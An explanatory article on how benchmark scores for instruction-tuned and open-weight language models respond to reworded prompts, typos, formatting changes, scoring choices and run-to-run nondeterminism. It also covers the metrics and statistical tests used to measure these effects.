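# How robust instruction-tuned and open-weight language models are to reworded inputs and distribution shift

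## Test scores and small changes to the input

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps answering correctly when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer, such as a rephrased question or a misspelled word.

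Researchers test robustness with perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to a model's input, and see whether the output changes. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it. Checking that a given rewording preserves meaning is a separate task. Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of input a model was trained on and the kind it is given. For example, a model may receive clinical notes or text in a regional dialect when its training data contained hardly any.

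### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of values for each number and computes with those.

Different tokenizers cut the same text differently. One may split "dogs" into "dog" and "s" while another keeps it whole (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). A tokenizer's vocabulary depends mostly on which strings are frequent in the text developers built it from. A tokenizer built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to hold "teh" as a single token than one built from edited prose. Swapping two letters, which a human reader barely notices, gives the model a different token number, or several numbers where there had been one.

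A model can also fail on correctly spelt words when its tokenizer splits them badly. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) describes Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model whose tokenizer may cut "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness", none of which relates to being happy. In a few examples, a small edit that avoided such a split, such as using a synonym, turned a wrong output into a right one. These examples show that the effect occurs, but they are too few to show how common it is.

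The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

### Base models, instruction tuning and open weights

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about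 the governor of Florida, an Internet gambling law and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had instruction tuning and further training, gives the name and the dates in office in two sentences and stops.

Instruction tuning continues a model's training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but according to Lambert, developers score only its predictions of the response tokens, so that it learns to produce answers rather than imitate users' questions. Most assistants then go through more training on human preferences between answers and on tasks whose results a program can check, but people still commonly call the finished model instruction-tuned.

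A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one for which anyone can obtain the complete weights, the tokenizer, a description of the architecture and enough code to compute the full probability distribution for any input. Both base models and tuned models can be open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight. Users of a closed model send text through an interface and get text back, without seeing the steps in between.

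A smaller group of developers also publishes the training data and code. *Instella* (2025) presents a model released this way and lists OLMo and SmolLM as others. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents another, released with its datasets, training code and major intermediate versions. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of how developers document the training of base models, counted 27 open-weight entries and 14 that were open source or reproducible. The survey found its entries through web searches, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the field.

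These differences determine what researchers can do in a robustness study. If they have the weights, they can read the model's probabilities and run exactly the same model again a year later. If they also have the training data, they can search it for the test questions. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in the training data.

### How a benchmark score comes about

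A benchmark consists of items, each a test question with its correct answer. An invented example is "Which organ releases insulin into the blood?", with the options A. Liver, B. Kidney, C. Pancreas and D. Spleen. The correct answer is C.

Whoever runs a test must choose a setting at every step between the test item and the final score. *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness, describes these steps. The program inserts each item into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout that might put "Question:" before the question, list the options on separate lines and end with "Answer:". It sends the result to the model and collects either probabilities or generated text. It may then clean up the response, for instance by extracting a letter from a sentence, before it compares the answer with the correct one and averages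 the results over all items.

Instruction-tuned models also need a chat template, the set of special markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, compares Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B. Developers tuned both from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's messages between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B labels every turn with the speaker's role. According to Hugging Face, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Even correct use of a template changes other parts of the input. lm-evaluation-harness's *Chat Templates* explains that switching the template on removes the space that the program otherwise puts before the answer, and splits any worked examples in the prompt into separate conversation turns.

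*Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, reports that certain tuned models occasionally scored higher without the chat template. Its developers therefore ran every task with and without the template and reported the better score. That is a fair way to estimate a model's best performance, but it leaves out the gap between the two scores, which is what matters for robustness.

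A testing program can take the model's choice to be whichever of the four answer letters has the highest probability after "Answer:". Suppose the correct answer is C, and the model gives 0.44 to C, 0.41 to A and little to the rest. The model gets the item right, but the score does not record how narrow the margin was.

Alternatively the program scores the full text of each option. It adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

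log P(answer) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so long answers start at a disadvantage. If "Liver" is one token with probability 0.25, and "Pancreas" is two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.24, then "Liver" has the higher sum. Many testers correct for length by dividing the sum by the number of characters. That gives −1.39/5 = −0.28 for "Liver" and −1.43/8 = −0.18 for "Pancreas", so "Pancreas" now scores higher, even though the model and its probabilities haven't changed.

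Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, measured how much such choices can change a ranking. They scored six small Norwegian base models, identical except for their training text, on the same group of tasks under two setups. One setup scored the full answer text, without listing the options in the prompt or correcting for length, and counted correct answers. The other listed the options, scored their letters and averaged the probability of the correct one. It also combined the tasks differently. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the model that ranked highest under one setup ranked lowest under the other. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that 12 of the 15 pairs swapped order.

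This is close to a worst case, because the models had only 2 billion parameters and were early in training. The setups also differed in several respects at once, so nobody can attribute the reversal to any one difference. Qian and colleagues also found that scoring the full answer text works best for small models, while letter scoring becomes competitive as models grow.

In **scoring by generation**, the model writes a response and a program searches it for the answer. This is closer to how people use assistants, and Lambert describes it as the standard for instruction-tuned models, which now usually write out their reasoning before they answer. The weak point is the search. If a reworded prompt leads a model to phrase a correct answer in a way that the search misses, the score falls even though the model's choice of answer has not changed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to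 Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a typical search, in which a program tries five text patterns (such as "the answer is" followed by a letter). A second language model, gpt-4o-mini, then also extracts the letter, and its result takes precedence over the patterns.

Generated answers to the same prompt can also differ between runs when the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. This variation is called sampling noise. The probabilities themselves stay the same from run to run, apart from tiny numerical differences.

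Testers often cannot choose how to score a model, because closed models generally do not expose the probabilities that probability-based scoring needs. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics questions, therefore scored open-weight models by probability and closed models by generated text. A gap between the two groups' scores reflects differences in both the models and the scoring methods.

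### One question in five forms

The table shows the insulin item under the kinds of perturbation most common in robustness studies. The correct answer in every row is still the pancreas.

| Form | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which organ releases insulin into the blood? | A. Liver B. Kidney C. Pancreas D. Spleen |
| Synonyms | Which organ secretes insulin into the bloodstream? | A. Liver B. Kidney C. Pancreas D. Spleen |
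| Changed sentence structure | By which organ is insulin released into the blood? | A. Liver B. Kidney C. Pancreas D. Spleen |
| Changed layout | QUESTION - Which organ releases insulin into the blood? | (1) Liver / (2) Kidney / (3) Pancreas / (4) Spleen |
| Typing errors | Whcih organ relases insulin into the blodo? | A. Liver B. Kidney C. Pancreas D. Spleen |

The sentence-structure row shows a syntactic perturbation, which keeps the content words ("organ", "release", "insulin", "blood") and changes the grammar around them. The layout row changes the prompt template but not the question's wording. It also requires a digit instead of a letter as the answer, so a tester who forgets to update the scoring will mark correct answers wrong. People can easily read the sentence with typing errors, but the errors break it into unfamiliar tokens.

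Testers also shuffle the answer options. This can change the letter of the correct answer but not its content, so they have to compare answers by content. A model that always picks "A" changes its answer each time a different option is listed as "A".

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

The usual summary of such a test is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the perturbed items, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's answer changes after the perturbation, whether for better or worse. The flip rate can be high even when the accuracy drop is zero, because answers that become correct can offset answers that become wrong.

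A model's score can stay the same after test items are reworded even if many of its answers change. For example, a model could get 70 of 100 items right in both wordings while 12 right answers become wrong and 12 wrong answers become right.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 | 18 |

The accuracy drop is 70 − 70 = 0, but at least 24 answers changed. The model may also have switched from one wrong option to another on some or all of the 18 items it got wrong both times. The flip rate is therefore between 24% and 42%, and finding the exact figure requires a record of the actual answers.

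Now compare a model that also starts at 70, loses 4 right answers to the rewording and keeps every other answer as it was. Its accuracy drop is 4 points and its flip rate is 4%. Judged by accuracy drop alone it is the less robust of the two models, although its answers were far steadier. An accuracy drop can never be larger than the flip rate, since each lost point requires a changed answer, but it can be much smaller. (How many of the flips would have happened by chance, without any rewording, is a matter for significance tests.)

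A leaderboard ranking usually rests on one wording, one layout and one scoring rule, so a small lead may disappear if any of them changes. This sensitivity matters to anyone who uses the ranking to choose a model, and at least as much to a company that offers a model to the public. Real users make typing errors, or write Turkish on an English keyboard and lose the letter "ş", one of the cases that Altıntaş and colleagues test. If the company tracks only average accuracy, it could see a steady 70% while a quarter of its customers get a different answer depending on how they phrase the question.

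*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found near-balanced flips of this kind when models are compressed, for instance by storing their weights with fewer digits. Compression changes the model rather than the input, but the effect on accuracy is the same. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled, so accuracy severely understated how much the compressed model's output differed from the original's.

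A rewording is more likely to flip an answer when the model's two leading options have similar probabilities. In the invented example above, C led A by 0.44 to 0.41. A rewording that shifted each by 0.02, to 0.42 and 0.43, would turn a right answer into a wrong one, but the same shift would not change an answer with a probability of 0.95. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found this pattern in six models on lightly edited French inputs. Overall accuracy fell only modestly, and the flips were concentrated in the quarter of items where the two leading options had been closest before the edit.

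Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested the effect of reordering answer options on 41 open-weight models and model versions across 12 benchmarks. They counted an item as flipping if any rotation of the options changed the content of the model's choice. When they compared a flipping item with a stable one, the flipping item had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time (the median over pairs of model and benchmark). More accurate models also flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate.

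A low flip rate does not show that a model's answers are correct, because the flip rate is calculated without an answer key. A model that chooses "Liver" under every order and every wording has a flip rate of zero on that item, whether or not that answer is correct. Ok and colleagues tested a remedy that combines the model's probabilities under an order of the options and its reverse. It reduced the number of flipping items by about a third, in part because the model now chose the same wrong option each time on some of them.

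## When a reworded question is still the same question

A changed answer counts against a model only if the rewording left the question the same. If the rewrite asks something else, a model that changes its answer may be reading it correctly. A fair comparison has to meet four conditions:

- Both wordings have the same correct answer.
- Both wordings give the reader the same information for reaching it.
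- A competent reader finds both about equally hard.
- The original prompt is clear enough for such a reader to know what the task is.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses only the conditions on answer and information to decide whether a perturbation preserves meaning. Difficulty is a separate matter, because a rewording can preserve meaning and still cause people to make mistakes, in which case a lower model score doesn't show a weakness specific to models. Clarity concerns the original prompt, because there is no fixed question for a rewording to preserve if nobody can tell what kind of answer the tester wants.

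Rewording a question can change its meaning without changing its answer. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students compared 800 questions with their perturbed versions. On CommonsenseQA, one of the four datasets, they judged that 87% of the pairs were equivalent in meaning and 91% had the same answer.

### Hard cases

Suppose three people are in a room. Ana speaks Spanish and English, Ben speaks English and French, and Chen speaks French and Mandarin. "Everyone here speaks two languages" is true. "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" is false on its most natural reading, which is that all three share two particular languages. A program that turns active sentences into passive ones would treat the two sentences as equivalent. Some readers accept either meaning for either sentence, so careful annotators could disagree about whether the pair matches. The passive version of the insulin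 question doesn't have this problem because it has no words like "everyone" and "two" whose order affects the meaning.

Replacing a word with a synonym is most likely to change a question when the word is a technical term. A thesaurus lists "speed" and "velocity" together, but velocity in physics includes direction, so a car going round a circular track at a steady 50 km/h has a constant speed and a changing velocity. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" keeps the answer but makes the question harder for anyone without medical training, so testers have to decide who counts as a competent reader. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a model that grades students' answers and found that automatic synonym substitution hurt the grading more than typos did. It also notes that the model could reject an answer when the substitution had changed its meaning or broken its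 grammar, so some of those rejections may have been right.

"It is false that the solution is not acidic" is logically equivalent to "the solution is acidic", but it is harder to read. The double negative "not uncommon" is weaker than "common", so swapping one for the other also changes the meaning. Testing people on both wordings is the only way to tell whether the extra difficulty is specific to models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday reasoning problems and found similar inconsistencies in both, including when two prompts differed by a single word.

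A typo can change a question by producing another valid word. The ileum is part of the small intestine and the ilium is part of the hip, so one wrong letter in "Where is the ileum?" changes the correct answer. Removing accents can also make different words identical, as when French "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) both become "pecheur". Often, though, the reader can tell which word was meant. Tran (2026) gives an example in *perturber*, a catalogue of perturbations from IBM Research: "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?". A person would read "off" as "of", but a model switched from the correct answer, wind, to snow.

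### How studies check their rewordings

Much of the early evidence on validity comes from adversarial attacks, programs that search for edits that make a model fail. Changing the correct answer is an easy way to do that, so these programs tend to collect invalid edits. For *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) took the output of such programs on five language tasks, filtered it automatically and showed each remaining example to five annotators. They kept an example if at least four annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. In their summary, around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

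Their own breakdown supports a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples, either because an edit that fooled one model did not fool two others or because it changed too many words. Failing to fool a second model is not evidence that an edit changed the meaning. Of the examples that people reviewed, 30–40% were rejected because the annotators did not agree with each other, and another 20–30% because they chose a different label. Depending on how those two ranges are combined, people rejected between about 45% and 70% of the examples they saw. Even that rate makes an unfiltered attack score nearly useless as a measure of robustness.

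Other studies also found that attacks can change the sentiment people see in a text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults labelled texts as positive or negative. They were right on 89% of the originals and 72% of the attacked versions, so a 17-point drop in a model's accuracy on those texts would be no larger than the drop for people. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people edited texts by hand to fool a classifier, and only 58% of their successful edits kept the original sentiment.

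Results also depend on what testers ask the annotators. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether the edit preserves the meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words. For example, one edit reported in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) changed a single word but also the meaning, turning "Teck was a professional athlete" into "Teck was a professional maid". In that paper's manual scoring, only 11% of the adversarial examples kept their meaning.

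Many recent studies have a language model write the paraphrases. These preserve the meaning more often, but the rate depends heavily on the model. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B preserved the meaning in 96%, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency is a poor guide to whether the meaning was preserved. The rate also depends on how strict the check is. In an audit of 50 supposedly harmless paraphrases in *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), 36 passed under a strict criterion and 43 under a lenient one.

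Sometimes the original question is flawed. For *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), two authors checked 690 factual questions without seeing any model's answers. A question passed only if its source answer was correct and stable, its wording was unambiguous, both paraphrases kept the intended answer, and the wrong options were in fact wrong. Only 462 (67%) passed, and a later check removed five more. The share with bad paraphrases must be lower than the third that failed, because a question could fail on any of these points.

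Annotators do not always agree about paraphrases. *Say It Another Way* (2025) measured agreement between two annotators on paraphrases that switched between active and passive voice. Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.51 for ChatGPT's paraphrases and 0.33 for DeepSeek's. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the low figures do not mean that the annotators saw different meanings.

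Model judges cost less than human judges. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to rewrite 285 prompts, with instructions to keep every number, object and option. Two models from other developers then judged each rewrite independently, and 262 rewrites remained. Using several judges guards against errors specific to one model, but not against errors that models share. A judge can also miss obvious changes in meaning. Tran's judge, Llama 3.3 70B, ruled that "What is the capital of France" had the same meaning as a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France", although "Paris" does not seem to answer the second question.

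*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, provides a more direct comparison by using clinicians as a control group. The clinicians judged both the original and the perturbed cases, and the analysis kept only those where their majority verdict stayed the same. On these cases, DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points on average and Qwen 13.0, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost 1.3. This is good evidence that the large drops did not come from changed medical content. The method controls less well for difficulty, because individual clinicians can change their minds without changing the majority verdict.

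### Vague prompts

A prompt can also be too vague to set a task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier work comes from such prompts. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A minimal prompt for a review gave the text followed by an unfinished sentence such as "My feedback to the film is". An instruction prompt named the task and listed the permitted labels, "negative" and "positive". They took the minimal prompts from earlier studies and modelled the instruction prompts on published ones. Where they could not find ten that differed enough, they used GPT-4o to write the rest.

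They ran three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They scored every model both by label probabilities and by searching its generated text. The table shows selected results as mean accuracy over ten prompts, with the standard deviation between prompts in brackets. A large deviation means the score depended heavily on which prompt they used.

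| Model and task | Scoring | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, MMLU | Probabilities | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned, MMLU | Probabilities | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B base, reviews | Probabilities | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) |
| Llama 2 13B base, news | Probabilities | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, reviews | Generated text | 4.1 (3.6) | 72.7 (21.3) |

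On MMLU, specific instructions removed nearly all of the variation for Llama 3.1. But on film reviews they made Llama 3.2 less accurate and more variable, and on news they lowered the accuracy of all three base models. The 4.1% in the last row is far below the 50% that guessing would give because the model usually kept writing about the film, so the search found no usable label.

The label probabilities account for part of this. With minimal news prompts, Llama 3.1 base gave the label "world" an average probability of 0.00005, against 0.11 with instructions. Scoring by probability then means picking the largest of four tiny numbers. Llama 3.2 reached its 82.6% on reviews with label probabilities averaging below 0.005, so Pecher and colleagues go too far in regarding such choices as more or less random. Within each group of ten, however, the prompts that gave the labels above-average probability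 always had the higher mean accuracy. For Llama 3.1 base on MMLU, the minimal prompts with above-average label probability averaged 52.7% accuracy and the others 22.4%, which is slightly below guessing. Together with the overall mean, those figures imply that seven prompts worked and three did not get the model to choose a letter. Those three therefore account for most of the 14-point deviation. Across prompts, the correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1, but only 0.34 for Llama 2.

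Pecher and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct label from a model's internal values at each layer. Probes on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance in the last layers, except in Llama 2, where it fell much earlier. They conclude that vague prompts mainly disrupt the output stage and leave the model's processing of the task largely intact. But a probe learns the task from labelled examples, so it can succeed even when the prompt doesn't explain the task. Its success shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model would have used it.

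Another weakness of the comparison is that the instruction prompts are more alike than the minimal ones, as well as more specific, and either difference could reduce the variation. All ten MMLU instruction prompts end with "Answer:", while the minimal ones end in several different ways, including "I think it is" and "Everything points to".

Even with specific instructions, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 remained sensitive to the choice of prompt, and its accuracy on news had a standard deviation of 13.4 points between prompts. Pecher and colleagues recommend adding two worked examples per label as the most consistent remedy, but when they scored answers by probability, this changed the mean accuracy of instruction prompts on news by less than 0.2 points in every model. On film reviews, the same tuned model had a standard deviation of 19.5 points when it generated answers, and using its chat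 template cut that to 3.7. So vague wording explains much of the variation on MMLU, a missing chat template explains some of it elsewhere, and the variation on news remains unexplained. All of this evidence comes from three small models of one family, the newest from 2024.

### When two studies both test "typos"

Even valid perturbations are hard to compare across studies because researchers usually write their own code for them. By default, Romanou and colleagues give each word a 50% chance of a typo, or about ten typos in a twenty-word question. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses a language model to generate typos, and a judge model rated them 4.94 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning. If one model loses eight points in the first test and another loses two in the second, we can't tell which is more robust to typos.

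Category names also vary between papers. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) counts changes in letter case and reordered answer options as "format" perturbations. Tran classifies changes in case as "character" perturbations and uses "formatting" only for layout and markup.

Tran tries to standardize the definitions with a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a name, a description and stated settings.

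| Family | Typical edits |
|---|---|
| Control | None (returns the text unchanged) |
| Word level | Typos, synonyms, dropped or split words |
| Character | Capitals, removed accents, look-alike letters from other alphabets |
| Formatting | Line breaks, tabs, list markers |
| Schema | Reordered fields in a machine-readable description of the output |
| Normalization | "e.g." written out as "for example", straight quotes made curly |
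| Padding | Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at both ends |
| Context | An emotional plea placed before the question |
| Paraphrasing | Active to passive, simpler wording, translation into another language and back |
| Reasoning | Double negatives, reordered premises |
| Adversarial | Hidden instructions |

The software applies one perturbation per call. Given the same text, settings and seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices), the rule-based perturbations return the same output every time. Two research groups can therefore run the same edit and report it by name. They still have to agree on which edit to use, because the catalogue has three kinds of typo: random ones, ones modelled on real keyboard slips and ones written by a language model. Perturbations written by a language model, including all paraphrases, can differ between runs, so groups would have to share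 the rewritten questions themselves.

An edit with a standard definition can still be invalid for some items. Tran's judge rated formatting, normalization and padding edits as always preserving the meaning and word-level edits as doing so 74% of the time, but the test used only six input texts. Validity also depends on the question. Swapping "their" for "there" is harmless in most science questions, but it can change the correct answer to a question about which sentence uses "their" correctly.

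## Telling a wording effect from chance and from general sensitivity

When a model's answers change after a rewording that keeps the meaning of every question, that particular rewording may not be the cause. Some answers would have changed if the tester had run the original prompt again, and others would have changed under almost any rewording. Testers can rule out these explanations by comparing the answers to the reworded prompts with a suitable baseline. The table lists three such comparisons, from least to most strict.

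| Compare the perturbed answers with | A difference that remains is larger than |
|---|---|
| One answer to each original question | a chance imbalance between lost and gained answers |
| Repeated answers to each original question | the model's own variation from run to run |
| Answers to harmless paraphrases | the effect of rewording in general |

The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that answers depend on the exact wording of a prompt, a tester has to rule out run-to-run variation. To show that passive sentences in particular confuse a model, or that it treats women differently from men, the tester also has to show that harmless paraphrases have a smaller effect than the change being tested.

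### Lost and gained answers

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, compares perturbed answers with the originals. It uses only the items whose result changed. Suppose a rewording turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones. If it had no effect on accuracy, each of the 42 changed items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the tester would expect about 21 of each. The test statistic is:

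(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 ≈ 7.7

If there were no real effect, chance would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one at least this large about 0.55% of the time. This 0.55% is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

The formula leaves out items whose result did not change. A net loss of 18 answers is a drop of 3.6 points on 500 items and 0.36 points on 5,000, but the statistic is 7.7 in both cases. A significant drop can therefore be too small to matter. The test can also miss large effects, because it measures only the imbalance between losses and gains. The model described earlier that lost 12 answers and gained 12 has a statistic of zero.

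Random variation between runs does not bias the test, because an answer that changes by chance is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But if testers reword only the items that the model got right the first time, chance can only turn right answers wrong. For example, if a model answers an item correctly 70% of the time and the tester keeps it because the first run was right, a second run of the same prompt would still be wrong 30% of the time. The tester could mistake those failures for errors caused by the rewording.

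### How much answers change without any rewording

A flip rate is hard to interpret without rerunning the same prompt. If a model answers C with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3, two runs give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A 42% flip rate after a rewording would then be entirely sampling noise.

Many testers try to avoid this by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature, T, is a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores (y) before turning them into probabilities:

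P(token i) = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σ exp(yⱼ/T)

Lower temperatures favour the leading token. In the insulin example, C had a probability of 0.44 and A had 0.41 at T = 1, a ratio of about 1.07 to 1. At T = 0.1, the ratio would be about 2 to 1. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

Even then, the same prompt often produces different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), fast software for running models chooses the order of additions according to the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the computation can be repeatable for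 any given batch. A user still sees varying answers because the batch also contains other people's requests.

*GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. When the lab used software whose results did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

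Rounding can change the chosen token only if the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. *M-GATE* (2026) therefore expects the remaining variation to affect only a few items. That is reasonable for one-word answers, but in a long answer a single early near-tie can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the GPUs, could change responses significantly, especially in reasoning models. Scoring by probability avoids random sampling, but rounding still shifts the probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes.

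In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much test scores vary when the same prompts are rerun. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and ran each combination ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs. With worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Answers tended to be less stable when outputs were longer.

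They also report a 72-point gap for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, between 75% and 3%, but this is not a difference between two runs. The 75% counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the 3% counts it as correct only if all ten did. A model that answers every question correctly half the time would score nearly 100% and nearly 0% on these measures, even though each run scored about 50%. (Best-to-worst gaps across different wordings grow in the same way.)

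Some of the unstable answers may also be errors in answer extraction, since Atil and colleagues warn that much of their extraction program is hard-coded. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its results were the same every time. Testers with open-weight models can therefore remove variation between runs if they accept slower runs.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact reruns with perturbed prompts at temperature zero. The reruns gave a distinct output in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. With perturbed prompts, the shares rose to 57% and 27%. The perturbations clearly had an effect, but some of gpt-4o-mini's variation occurred without them. These figures count any difference in the text, so they are a poor measure of how often the answer changed.

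Running each question once at temperature zero also discards information. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move variation from within questions to between them. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark. If the tester averages many answers per question at temperature 1, the variance of the question scores is 1/12. At temperature zero, every question scores 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4, the same increase that *GYROval* reports from Miller's case study. The tester then needs three times as many questions for an equally precise average.

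### Testing sampled answers

When testers have several answers to each prompt, they can use a permutation test to compare a rewording with reruns. Suppose a model answers the original question correctly in 9 of 10 runs and the reworded one in 4 of 10. If the rewording made no difference, it would not matter which prompt produced which answer. The tester therefore pools the 20 answers, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and records the difference between the groups. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one:

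p = (1 + number of random splits at least as extreme) / (1 + number of random splits)

In this example, about 5.7% of all possible splits are at least that uneven in either direction. With only ten answers per prompt, even a fall from 90% to 40% therefore just misses the usual 5% threshold. Testers can detect much smaller effects by shuffling the answers within each question and averaging the differences over many questions.

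A significant result is also less convincing if the tester ran many tests. With 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. McNemar's test on 30 losses and 12 gains gave a p-value of 0.0055, which would be significant for a single planned test but not for one of twelve. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, so testers need more answers or more items to compensate.

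### Shifts in probability that do not change the answer

If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the flip rate does not register the change. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over the answer options, it first takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and then computes:

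JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common.

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Answer flips | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |

The shift that doesn't change the answer has a JSD about 18 times as large as the one that does. Flip rate depends heavily on how many items are near a tie, while JSD uses the size of the shift on every item. JSD can therefore detect a consistent effect with far fewer items. But a detectable shift may never change an answer that a user sees, so testers who care about the practical effect need both measures.

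Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, combine JSD with a permutation test for free text, which has no fixed options to compare. They sample several responses to the original prompt and the same number to the perturbed one. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and responses with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba and colleagues then score how similar the original responses are to each other, which captures ordinary run-to-run variation, and how similar they are to the perturbed responses. The effect size is the JSD between these two sets of scores.

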